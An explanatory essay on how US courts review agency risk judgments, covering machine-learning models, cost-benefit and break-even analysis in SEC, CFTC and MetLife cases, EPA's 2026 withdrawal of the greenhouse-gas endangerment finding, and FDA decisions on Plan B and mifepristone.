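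However, an agency can disclose a machine-learning model more easily than it can explain one. Garland could ask why one point on a graph stood at hour 17, and a truck driver could have understood the answer. The note makes a similar comparison with a case about a government model of beluga whales in Alaska, where one variable represented killer whale attacks and a judge could consider whether it made sense. The values inside a machine-learning model have no such everyday meaning. The note concludes that an agency could probably satisfy a court by showing that it had designed and tested the model carefully, but that this would be a weak safeguard. Amazon, for example, spent years on a hiring model that turned out to mark down applications containing the word "women's", even though its engineers had tried to remove the bias.

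The note therefore suggests relying more on public scrutiny after a rule takes effect. *Columbia Falls* partly supports this, because EPA could not keep using a test once it knew the test had failed in practice. But in that case EPA had collected the landfill data itself and reopened the question. A drug company that found similar errors in the agency's model might first have to petition the agency to reconsider.

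## Must an agency put a number on the harm it wants to prevent?

An agency usually does not have to put a number on the harm it wants to prevent. No general rule requires agencies to express every benefit in dollars or lives, and courts have upheld rules whose benefits the agency described only in words. But an agency can lose in court if it ignores figures it could have used, or if it treats a benefit it cannot measure as worth nothing. This matters most for rules against rare disasters, because what companies pay each year to comply is fairly easy to count, while the benefit is a smaller chance of something that may never happen even without the rule.

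### When judges can review the sums

A cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's cost with the value of the harm it would prevent. Judges can review one if Congress told the agency to weigh costs, or if the agency relied on the analysis to justify its rule. Congress can also forbid an agency to consider cost, as it did for air-quality standards. In *Cotton Dust*, the Supreme Court observed that Congress "uses specific language" when it wants a cost-benefit analysis. Better Markets (2021), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, quoted this observation in a brief defending a financial regulator.

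Sometimes vaguer language is enough to require an agency to consider cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case on power plants' emissions of mercury and other hazardous pollutants, the Supreme Court held that the word "appropriate" did so. EPA had not considered cost when it decided to regulate, but it had done a formal study of costs and benefits by the time it set the limits. In her dissent, Kagan (2015) cited that study, which estimated that the benefits, including as many as 11,000 fewer premature deaths a year, were up to nine times the costs.

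Nearly all of those benefits came from reducing fine particles, which the same equipment would remove. EPA could quantify only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from cutting the hazardous pollutants themselves, against costs of $9.6 billion, although it said there were many others it could not quantify. The five justices in the majority did not decide whether EPA could count the benefits of reducing fine particles, because the agency had not relied on the study when it decided to regulate.

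The four dissenters thought EPA could wait until it set the limits to consider cost. But Kagan agreed that, unless Congress says otherwise, an agency must take costs into account "in some manner" before it imposes significant burdens. Both sides agreed that this does not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

If an agency volunteers an analysis and gets it wrong, a court may strike down a rule that might have survived without the analysis. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. SEC* (Smith, 2023), the Fifth Circuit quoted an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling that relying on an analysis with a "serious flaw" can make a rule unreasonable.

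### The price of a boardroom election

When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes a rule, it must consider the effect on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". The D.C. Circuit read this as requiring the SEC to work out a rule's economic consequences as best it can. The court had already faulted two SEC rules on this ground when it considered a third, on elections to company boards.

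Shareholders who want their own candidate on a board normally have to send out their own materials and campaign for votes. In 2010 the SEC voted three to two to make companies include some of these candidates in the materials they send to all shareholders. To nominate a candidate this way, shareholders had to have held at least 3% of the votes for three years. The SEC expected the rule to improve how companies were run and raise share values enough to justify its costs.

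The court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Ginsburg, 2011). Companies would probably spend money to defeat candidates they disliked, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told the SEC that recent contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million each. The SEC replied that directors' duties to shareholders might keep them from fighting a nomination, and that the 3% threshold would limit the number of contests. Ginsburg saw no evidence that directors ever hold back for that reason, and fewer contests would not make each one cheaper. The SEC made no estimate of its own, though it never claimed that one was impossible.

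It had also been inconsistent about how often shareholders would use the rule. When discussing costs, it predicted nominations at only 51 companies a year, but when discussing benefits, it cited letters that expected far more, including one that predicted nominations at "hundreds" of companies.

The SEC also claimed that the rule would improve companies' performance. It relied on two studies, one of boards that included some dissident directors and one of contested elections in general. It discounted many studies with contrary findings, including one that found companies did 19% to 40% worse than their peers in the two years after dissidents won seats. Ginsburg called the SEC's two studies "relatively unpersuasive" and said that evidence the SEC itself considered mixed was not enough to support that claim.

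His criticism of how the SEC handled the costs is hard to answer, because the SEC had usable figures and left them out. His treatment of the studies is more questionable. The SEC had given reasons for discounting the unfavourable ones, and economists seldom agree about the effects of a new corporate governance rule. If mixed evidence is never enough, the SEC can hardly act on any disputed question. Ten years later, in *Prometheus*, the Supreme Court let the FCC interpret two unfavourable studies for itself.

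### Share buybacks

Business groups later argued that *Business Roundtable* required the SEC to quantify a rule's effects whenever feasible. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in the 2023 case. Smith, who had also written the 1991 opinion on asbestos, pointed out that Congress told the SEC only to "consider" economic effects. The SEC can therefore choose its method, and an analysis in words may be enough.

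The SEC still lost the case over its rule on buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. A company may do this because it thinks the shares are cheap, or because raising earnings per share triggers a bonus for its executives. The rule required companies to report their daily purchases every quarter and explain why they had made them. The SEC said that many of the rule's effects "cannot be quantified" and asked the public for data that might help.

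The business groups suggested three ways to estimate the effects:

- use databases on executive pay to find out how often bonuses depend on earnings per share, and whether those companies buy back more shares;
- repeat a British study that had estimated how many buybacks triggered a bonus;
- examine how investors and share prices react in countries where companies disclose buybacks more often.

The SEC did not respond to these suggestions until oral argument, which was too late under *Chenery*. It relied on the FCC's win in *Prometheus*, but the FCC had asked for data and received almost none, while the SEC had received what it asked for and ignored it.

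Smith also objected that the SEC had never shown that improper buybacks were a real problem. The SEC argued that investors could not tell proper buybacks from improper ones, and that this uncertainty was harmful even if improper ones were rare. Smith answered that "tolerance of uncertainty varies depending on considerations of likelihood and severity". If improper buybacks hardly ever happen, investors have little reason to worry about them. The court gave the SEC 30 days to repair the rule. The SEC missed the deadline, and Smith cancelled the rule that December.

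That reasoning could help an agency that is trying to prevent something much worse than a bad buyback. If the amount of uncertainty a court will tolerate depends partly on how severe the harm is, a judge should accept a less certain forecast when the possible harm is very large. Smith did not need to say how much less certain the forecast could be.

The Fifth Circuit may since have moved closer to requiring numbers. In August 2025 it sent other SEC rules back because the agency had failed to "consider and quantify" their cumulative economic impact, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *NAPFM v. SEC*. The Chamber filed a brief against the rules, so it may overstate the holding's breadth.

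### "Measure the immeasurable"

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wanted more information about mutual funds that trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. It required funds that traded more than a set amount of these contracts to register and report to it. The Chamber of Commerce and a trade group for the funds sued, complaining that the CFTC had not put a precise number on how much the reports would help to prevent another crisis.

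In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Sentelle, 2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's rule and wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Congress had told the CFTC to consider costs and benefits in light of five factors, such as protecting the public and sound risk management, and the court found it sufficient that the CFTC had discussed all five.

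The challengers also said that the CFTC lacked data about the market. Sentelle replied that the rule was a way to get those data, and that nothing in the law put the agency in the "catch-22" of needing them first. This reasoning especially helps an agency that wants companies to report on a poorly understood danger, because what the agency doesn't know is part of the case for the rule.

Two of the three judges had also sat in *Business Roundtable*, and the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The costs of past board elections were known, but nobody had figures for how much a fund's reports reduce the chance of a crash. The CFTC had also explained why existing regulation left a gap, while the SEC had not done so for investment companies. But registering and filing reports is a fairly light burden, and a judge might expect a fuller explanation for a rule that cost billions.

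### Unknown does not mean zero

An agency can also err by leaving an uncertain benefit out of its calculations. The D.C. Circuit criticised FMCSA, the truck-safety agency, for this in *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004), the court's first ruling on the 11-hour driving limit. The agency's crash model left out the effect of driving time because the agency could not tell how large the effect was. The court, in an opinion also by Sentelle, said that this uncertainty was no reason to disregard the effect. The court did not need this point to decide the case, but Ginsburg relied on another passage from the same opinion when he faulted the SEC for failing to choose between competing estimates or even "to hazard a guess".

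The Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to climate change in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). NHTSA had used a cost-benefit analysis to decide how much fuel new pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles could burn. It gave no value to lower carbon dioxide emissions because published estimates varied too widely. The court said that the value was "certainly not zero". NHTSA had put figures on other uncertain effects, including traffic congestion and energy security, so it could not leave this one out merely because it was uncertain.

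This is consistent with the CFTC case. The CFTC described a benefit in words and gave it weight in its decision, whereas NHTSA used a calculation to set how strict its standard would be, so leaving a benefit out of the calculation had the same effect as valuing it at zero.

### MetLife

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if trouble at the company "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. Congress had in mind companies like AIG, the insurer that the government rescued in 2008. In December 2014 the council chose MetLife, the largest life insurer in the United States, for this supervision, over the dissent of its member with insurance expertise.

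The council assumed that MetLife was already in serious distress and asked how the damage might spread, without estimating how likely that distress was. Banks and investors that had lent to MetLife or traded with it might lose money. If many policyholders asked for cash at once, MetLife might have to sell assets quickly, which would push down prices for everyone else.

MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation in March 2016. She found three faults:

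- In guidance published in 2012, the council had said that it would look at a company's vulnerability to distress, using factors such as its debts and how closely other regulators watched it. For MetLife it used those factors only to assess the damage, and it denied that it had changed its approach. An agency may change its policy, but it has to admit that it is doing so.
- The guidance also defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The council listed who was exposed to MetLife but did not estimate what they would actually lose.
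- The council refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. Collyer thought *Michigan v. EPA* required it to do so, because Congress had told the council to consider any other risk-related factors it deemed "appropriate". She also noted MetLife's argument that heavy costs could make the company more likely to fail.

Collyer held the council to a promise in its own guidance. Her ruling was therefore narrower than the rule lawyers sometimes cite it for, that a regulator must estimate the odds of a disaster before it acts. A regulator that had made no such promise could still argue that "could pose a threat" requires it to assess only the damage.

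Her ruling on cost is broader but easier to dispute. In *Michigan*, EPA had to decide whether regulation was "appropriate" at all. The council's statute applied that word to additional "risk-related" factors, and the cost of complying with supervision is not obviously one of those. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, so the D.C. Circuit never ruled on either point.

The council has changed its policy twice since then. In 2019 it said that it would estimate the likelihood of distress and do a cost-benefit analysis before designating a company. In 2023 it abandoned both commitments, arguing in part that an official estimate of a named company's chance of failure would be speculative and might start a panic.

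### Turning the question around

When an agency cannot estimate a benefit, it can use break-even analysis to calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Federal agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $13 million, a figure based largely on how much extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. At that value, the deaths alone would cost $13 trillion. Dividing $1 billion by $13 trillion gives 1 in 13,000, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by that much.

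On average, such a rule would save 77 lives a year, for the same money as a traffic rule that saved 77 drivers. That makes the price look reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rule works. Whether a cut of 1 in 13,000 is plausible depends first on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with:

| Annual chance without the rule | Share of that chance the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% |
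| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | More than all of it, so the rule cannot break even |

Someone then has to judge whether the rule would remove that share. An agency would need many thousands of years of records to detect such a small change, so it has to reason from how the catastrophe would come about. If engineers have good grounds to think that a required safeguard would stop one such catastrophe in ten, the rule breaks even as long as the annual chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 1,300. A court can examine the tests behind the one-in-ten estimate, but it has much less evidence to examine for the 1-in-1,300 figure, which may be little more than expert opinion.

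Like the *Ethyl* test of probability and severity, the method makes a rule easier to justify when the agency imagines a larger disaster. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth, the same $1 billion rule needs to cut the annual probability by only about 1 in 100 million. Judges who followed Smith would presumably ask for evidence that the danger was real before they gave weight to the arithmetic.

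Breaking even also doesn't show that a rule is the best choice. If a version costing $100 million achieved nine-tenths of the same reduction, the other $900 million would buy only the remaining tenth. An agency still has to explain why it rejected the cheaper version.

### Is a guess better than no number?

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, wants agencies to quantify what they can and use break-even analysis for the rest. He thinks courts should demand a reasonable explanation when an agency leaves out a number, but should accept that the information sometimes does not exist. In his view, a court could uphold even an expensive rule against financial crises without a figure for its benefits.

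John Coates, also at Harvard Law School, is more sceptical. In a 2015 Yale Law Journal article, he examined six financial rules and concluded that nobody could reliably calculate their costs and benefits, because the data were poor and the answers depended on disputed models of the whole economy. He called the results "guesstimates" and feared that judges would use them to strike down rules without improving them.

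Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of the University of Chicago want agencies to estimate a rule's benefits and costs even when the agencies are very unsure of them. They argue that an agency that adopts a rule already believes its benefits exceed its costs, so it may as well publish the estimate behind that belief and correct it as evidence comes in. They also think judges can review these analyses and should do so more often.

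The break-even example supports part of each argument. Coates is right that nobody can calculate the chance of an unprecedented disaster with any precision. But an agency that spends $1 billion a year to prevent one is in effect assuming that the rule cuts the chance by at least 1 in 13,000, and the public can dispute that assumption only if the agency states it. The remaining disagreement is about what judges would do with the number. *Business Roundtable* gives Coates some reason to worry, although the SEC's refusal to estimate campaign costs did not protect it either.

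### What the White House requires

Presidents require more analysis than courts do. Under an executive order from 1993, agencies must assess the costs and benefits of rules with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. A White House document called Circular A-4 contains detailed instructions. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the 2003 version.

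The 2003 text directs agencies to quantify benefits where possible and recommends break-even analysis (also called threshold analysis) where they cannot. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, it calls for a formal analysis of the probabilities, so an agency could not rely on the simple division above. It also directs agencies to discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. At 3%, preventing a death 50 years from now counts for about 23% as much as preventing one today, and at 7% it counts for about 3% as much.

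In February 2025 another order extended White House review to independent agencies such as the SEC and the CFTC, which had largely been exempt. Challengers cannot enforce any of these orders in court, but the White House can hold up a rule that does not comply. The January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. The offset requirement does not count benefits, so even a rule that easily breaks even needs savings from elsewhere.

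## Can an agency withdraw a finding of danger?

An agency can withdraw a finding of danger, but it must give a court a reasoned explanation, as NHTSA had to when it dropped its passive-restraint requirement. The biggest current test concerns EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, a judgment that greenhouse gases may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. EPA must regulate once it makes such a finding, so withdrawing one can remove many rules at once. EPA withdrew this one on 12 February 2026. It relied mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act and dropped an earlier argument that climate science was too uncertain. No court has yet decided whether the withdrawal was lawful.

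### Swearing on television

The leading case on changes of policy is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the FCC had not treated a single unscripted expletive as a violation of its indecency rules. It changed its position in 2004, and later found that Fox had violated the rules by broadcasting two award shows in which celebrities swore. A court of appeals ruled that the FCC had not adequately explained the change, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling five to four.

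Justice Scalia wrote that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for a new policy that the statute allows. It need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain itself in more detail if its new factual findings contradict its old ones or if people rely heavily on the old policy. Justice Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, added that an agency may not "disregard contrary or inconvenient factual determinations that it made in the past".

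An agency that says its earlier science was wrong therefore has to address that science. If it says instead that it never had the legal power to act, it may not have to address the science, but after *Loper Bright* judges will decide for themselves whether it had that power.

### Declining to judge

The 2009 finding began with a 1999 petition in which environmental groups asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act did not cover global climate change and that regulating would be unwise even if it did. It cited gaps in the science, its preference for voluntary programmes, and the president's need for bargaining power with developing countries.

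The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against EPA in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, held that the Clean Air Act's definition of "air pollutant" covers greenhouse gases. He rejected EPA's policy reasons for not regulating them because those reasons had nothing to do with the statutory question of whether a pollutant contributes to air pollution that may endanger people. EPA could decline to regulate only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. It could not just point to uncertainty about some features of the climate. If the uncertainty was "so profound" that it prevented a reasoned judgment, EPA had to say so.

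In dissent, Scalia noted that the Act doesn't list acceptable reasons for putting off a judgment, and he saw nothing wrong with practical ones. He also thought EPA had already said that the science was too uncertain, since it had quoted at length from a National Research Council report on what scientists did not know. His first point has some force, because the majority's phrase "so profound" isn't in the statute. But without such a limit, an agency could avoid an unwelcome duty forever by never making the judgment that triggers it.

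### The finding and its evidence

EPA issued its endangerment finding for greenhouse gases in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that such a finding has two parts. The agency must find that the pollution may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare, and that the emissions in question cause or contribute to that pollution. On the first part, EPA relied mostly on large scientific reviews by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (a United Nations body), the U.S. government's climate research programme and the National Research Council. It concluded that human emissions were "very likely" the main cause of recent warming, and it expected harm from heat waves, worse air quality and extreme weather. On the second part, it calculated that American vehicles emitted about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases and 23% of the country's.

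Industry groups and several states sued, and a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). The challengers argued that EPA had handed its judgment over to outside bodies. The court said EPA had used those bodies' reviews as evidence and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it considered a scientific question. The court accepted that some uncertainty remained, but said this was not enough to invalidate the finding under a precautionary statute.

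The challengers also argued that EPA should have stated the concentration of greenhouse gases, or the amount of warming, at which danger begins. The court held that EPA did not have to set a minimum threshold. It followed *Ethyl*, which had set no fixed probability of harm, and let EPA judge the evidence as a whole.

The panel also rejected industry's argument, revived in 2026, that EPA should have considered whether regulation would work and how far people could adapt to a warmer climate. The judges thought that *Massachusetts* ruled this out because the finding is a scientific judgment, not a policy decision. The Supreme Court later reviewed a different part of the case, on permits for factories and power plants, but declined to review the finding.

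### Legal grounds and scientific ones

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars, lorries and their engines. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law programme, sort EPA's new reading of the vehicle provision, section 202(a), into three arguments:

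- The section covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Greenhouse gases do harm indirectly, by changing the climate of the whole planet.
- EPA must ask whether emissions from new American vehicles endanger people by themselves, not whether they add to a dangerous total. EPA now considers their effect trivial.
- EPA must weigh the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it makes a finding, and in this case regulation would cost a lot and achieve almost nothing.

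EPA also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any power of great economic and political importance that an agency claims. Finally, EPA said repeal would be justified even if it had the power to regulate, because the standards were futile.

The local-exposure argument and the major questions doctrine are legal arguments, and a court could accept either without deciding anything about the climate. The other arguments all depend on the factual claim that removing these emissions would hardly matter. Kranz and colleagues therefore say that EPA's case still rests on a scientific conclusion, even though EPA dropped its openly scientific argument.

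In its August 2025 proposal, EPA argued that the science was too uncertain to support the finding. It relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Energy Department had engaged to write "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change". Two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the working group. On 30 January 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts declared that the working group had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements for open meetings, open records and balance, according to Harvard EELP. By then the department had been forced to release the working group's records, and the Environmental Defense Fund had used them to ask EPA to retract the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026).

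EPA announced the final rule 13 days after the judgment and left out its argument that the science was uncertain. It therefore didn't have to defend the report, or explain under *Fox* why it now rejected the science it had accepted in 2009. But under *Chenery* its lawyers can't bring the argument back in court. EPA has also given up the exception in *Massachusetts* for profound uncertainty, since it no longer claims that the science is too uncertain for it to decide.

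EPA did not avoid science completely, since the rule describes the links between vehicle emissions and harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted by intervening and confounding factors". EPA presents this as a reason Congress cannot have meant the Act to apply. A court might instead treat it as a factual finding that contradicts EPA's 2009 finding, and expect the fuller explanation that *Fox* requires.

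### Four new models

In place of the report, EPA used models to estimate how global temperature would change if American vehicles emitted no greenhouse gases. It concluded that the effect would be de minimis, meaning too small to matter.

The public first saw this modelling in the final rule. In *Notice of Intent to Sue to Compel Agency Action* (2026), states and environmental groups complain that EPA ran four models, covering emissions, temperature and sea level, with new inputs and assumptions. The law firm Taft reports instead, in *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* (2026), that EPA drew on modelling someone had submitted during the rulemaking. The difference matters because courts let agencies use new material that merely confirms what they had already published, but are stricter if it replaces the rule's original basis.

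In 2007, a court struck down FMCSA's rule on truck drivers' hours after the agency published its crash model too late for comment. EPA's challengers have a stronger argument than the truckers did, because the Clean Air Act itself, and not just case law, requires EPA to publish the data and methods behind a proposed rule of this kind.

EPA has a good answer, though, because the same Act lets a court cancel a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error. EPA says that each of its legal grounds would justify the repeal independently. If the court accepts the argument about local exposure, the models become irrelevant. The challengers reply that EPA also used the futility claim to support its reading of the statute and its major questions argument, so the error affected all of its legal grounds.

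### Has the Supreme Court already answered?

The legal dispute is mostly about *Massachusetts*. Kranz and colleagues point out that EPA lost after making similar arguments in 2003, including that the Act deals only with local pollution. The Court held that the Act lets EPA regulate greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. Congress also listed effects on "climate" in the Act's definition of welfare.

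EPA replies that *Massachusetts* interpreted only the Act-wide definition of "air pollutant", and says that later rulings, including the one on factory permits, require a narrower reading in particular sections. It reads "climate" as local or regional weather. It also warns that the old reading has no limit, because it would require EPA to regulate water vapour, which also traps heat.

The first of these replies is hard to reconcile with the 2007 opinion, which was about section 202(a) and named new motor vehicles. *Loper Bright* doesn't help EPA much either, because the 2007 majority rejected the agency's reading of the Act, over a dissent that would have deferred to it. The major questions doctrine is more promising, because the Court has strengthened it since 2007. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation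 away from coal. But that decision limited how EPA may cut emissions from power plants and did not question whether greenhouse gases can endanger people.

On futility, the challengers can quote the Court's statements that American vehicles make a "meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations "by any standard" and that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. EPA can answer that the Court was explaining why Massachusetts had standing to sue, not what "contribute" means in section 202(a).

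Another weakness of the futility argument is that almost any single source of climate change looks small beside the total. Transport is the highest-emitting sector in the United States, so if its vehicles don't contribute enough, it is hard to think of an American source that would. EPA also has to defend a cut-off for what counts as too small a contribution, although a court held in 2012 that the agency did not need one for what counts as dangerous.

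The D.C. Circuit has to follow *Massachusetts*, but the Supreme Court can narrow or overrule it. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court. If EPA wins on its reading of the Act, no later administration could regulate these emissions unless Congress changed the law. A win on futility alone would be easier to undo, because a new administration could run the models again.

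### The case so far

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, according to *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (Chemnick, 2026). The challengers include 17 health and environmental organisations, about two dozen states, a trade group for electric transport, a trade union and 18 young people.

In April, EPA received four petitions to reconsider the rule and take comments on the modelling. Under the Clean Air Act, challengers normally cannot raise an objection in court that they did not raise during the comment period. But EPA must reopen the matter if they had no practical chance to raise the objection then and it is centrally relevant to the outcome. The challengers therefore fear that EPA could keep their complaint out of court by never answering the petitions. In June they gave notice that they would sue over the delay. The Act requires 180 days' notice for such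 a suit, so they had to wait until about 9 December.

The young people asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the repeal while the case continues, arguing that extra emissions would threaten their lives and burden their religious freedom. The carmakers' main trade association opposed the request, and the other challengers took no position. On 5 October the court refused, saying that the young people had not met the "stringent" requirements for a stay, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). Because the request relied on constitutional and religious-freedom claims, the refusal gives little indication of how the court will rule on the Clean Air Act or the modelling.

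On the same day, the court refused to pause the case for the reconsideration petitions. It left a dispute about the contents of the administrative record to the judges who will hear the main case. Some challengers want EPA to add the version of its response to comments that existed when it announced the rule, because EPA finalised the document afterwards. They also say EPA wrongly excluded two of their supplemental comments. The court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs. As of 25 November, the database listed no dates for the briefs or oral argument.

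### Power plants

EPA took a more cautious route with power plants, relying largely on technical findings when it repealed parts of its 2024 carbon standards on 17 September 2026. The 2024 rule had required some coal and gas plants to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. EPA now says that nobody has adequately demonstrated capture at that level, that it costs too much, and that the infrastructure it needs probably won't be ready by 2032. EPA also rejected a requirement for some coal plants to burn 40% natural gas, calling this inefficient and doubting that companies could build the pipelines by 2030.

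National Law Review (2026) observes that this gives EPA more control over the litigation, because courts still defer to agencies on technical questions. But under *Fox*, EPA has to explain why its view of carbon capture changed within two years, and anyone can quote the 2024 record. Environmental groups sued within hours. They also dispute whether EPA may repeal the standards without replacing them.

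EPA proposed a broader repeal at the same time, using the arguments from the vehicle rule. The proposal includes modelling of what would happen if American power plants emitted no greenhouse gases, and EPA again calls the effect de minimis. This time EPA put the modelling in a proposal and took comments until 2 November.

### Engineered plants

Courts have reviewed other attempts to deregulate. The Agriculture Department has regulated genetically engineered plants since 1987 because some might become pests or weeds. In 2020 it exempted plants with certain small genetic changes, such as a single deletion. It reasoned that conventional breeding could produce the same changes, so these plants were unlikely to pose a greater risk than conventionally bred ones. Farm and environmental groups sued.

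In *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*, federal judge James Donato in California cancelled the whole rule on 2 December 2024. He held that the department had not given a reasoned explanation for departing from its earlier position. The department had proposed in 2008 and 2017 to start using its legal power over noxious weeds when reviewing engineered plants, but the final rule did not do so.

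Donato did not find that the exempted plants were dangerous. Many plant scientists agree with the department that the risk depends on a plant's traits and not on the method used to produce them. The department could try to exempt the plants again with a better explanation. In the meantime, the older regulations came back into force, including for plants that companies had developed expecting them to be exempt.

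## How closely do judges examine FDA's drug-safety decisions?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell and on what conditions, and judges have seldom questioned its medical judgment. The exceptions involve two drugs, the emergency contraceptive Plan B and the abortion pill mifepristone. In the Plan B cases, a judge found that political officials had overridden FDA's scientists. In the mifepristone cases, judges have faulted FDA's own reasoning, some because they thought its restrictions too loose and others too strict.

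### Plan B

Plan B can prevent pregnancy after sex, but it works less well the longer a woman waits, so having to see a doctor first can keep it from working. In 2001 health groups petitioned FDA to allow sales without a prescription. FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour in December 2003, and its scientific staff agreed. FDA's leaders refused, saying they had too little evidence about younger teenagers. In 2006 they allowed sales without a prescription, but only to women aged 18 and over.

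Judge Korman, in *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), ruled against the agency. He found that it had "acted in bad faith and in response to political pressure", a passage quoted in the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. von Eschenbach*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Several departures from FDA's normal procedure persuaded him:

- Senior officials took the decision away from the staff who normally made it.
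- They decided to refuse before the staff had finished reviewing the data.
- They overruled the advisers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found no other case between 1994 and 2004 in which FDA refused over-the-counter sale after its advisers had recommended it.
- They would not extrapolate from older teenagers to younger ones, although FDA normally did so.
- They delayed repeatedly, and moved mainly when the Senate was considering whether to confirm a new commissioner.

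FDA's staff and senior officials had agreed that 17-year-olds could use the drug safely, and Korman wrote that the agency's reason for excluding them "lacks all credibility". He gave FDA 30 days to let 17-year-olds buy it and told the agency to reconsider the rest of its decision.

By December 2011 FDA's scientists and leaders agreed, and the commissioner was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered her to refuse, saying the maker had too little data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant. Five days later FDA also denied the old petition, for reasons much like those Korman had rejected, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*.

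In April 2013 Korman struck down the age limit and the rule that pharmacies keep the drug behind the counter. JURIST's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013) reports that he doubted Sebelius had the power to overrule FDA, and held that her decision was arbitrary even if she did. This time he ordered FDA to allow unrestricted sales. The government appealed, arguing that only FDA can approve a drug. Korman replied that the public "can have confidence that the FDA's judgment is being vindicated", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The government dropped its appeal that June, so no higher court ruled on his reasoning.

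### The Texas order on mifepristone

Doctors use mifepristone with a second drug, misoprostol, to end early pregnancies. FDA approved it in 2000 with strict conditions and has since relaxed them:

- In 2000, only doctors could prescribe it, patients had to make three visits in person, and doctors had to report serious complications.
- In 2016, FDA let nurse practitioners prescribe it, cut the visits to one, and raised the limit from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten. Prescribers now had to report only deaths.
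- In 2021, during the pandemic, FDA stopped enforcing the remaining visit, so patients could receive the drug by post.
- In 2023, it removed that requirement permanently.

A group of anti-abortion doctors challenged the approval and the first two sets of changes. On 7 April 2023 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, in Texas, suspended all of them. He objected that no study had tested the drug under the conditions on its label. In the main trials before approval, for example, doctors had used ultrasound to check how far along each pregnancy was, but FDA did not require ordinary prescribers to do so. He made a similar objection to the 2016 changes.

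Some of Kacsmaryk's evidence was poor. He cited two studies by researchers at the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, including one that reported a steep rise in emergency-room visits after medication abortions. The publisher, Sage, retracted both in February 2024, along with a third by the same group, citing undisclosed conflicts of interest and serious faults in the research. The researchers dispute the retractions. Kacsmaryk also cited figures on regret from an analysis of 98 anonymous posts on the website Abortion Changes You. Such posts cannot establish a rate, just as complaints about foam insulation could not in *Gulf South*. But he used this material mainly to describe harm to patients, so discrediting it does not answer his criticism of FDA's trials.

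### The Fifth Circuit's narrower ruling

The Supreme Court blocked Kacsmaryk's order within two weeks, so it never took effect. That August the Fifth Circuit held that the challenge to the 2000 approval was probably too late, but that FDA had probably acted unlawfully in 2016 and 2021. The court relied mostly on FDA's own documents, not on the studies that Sage later retracted.

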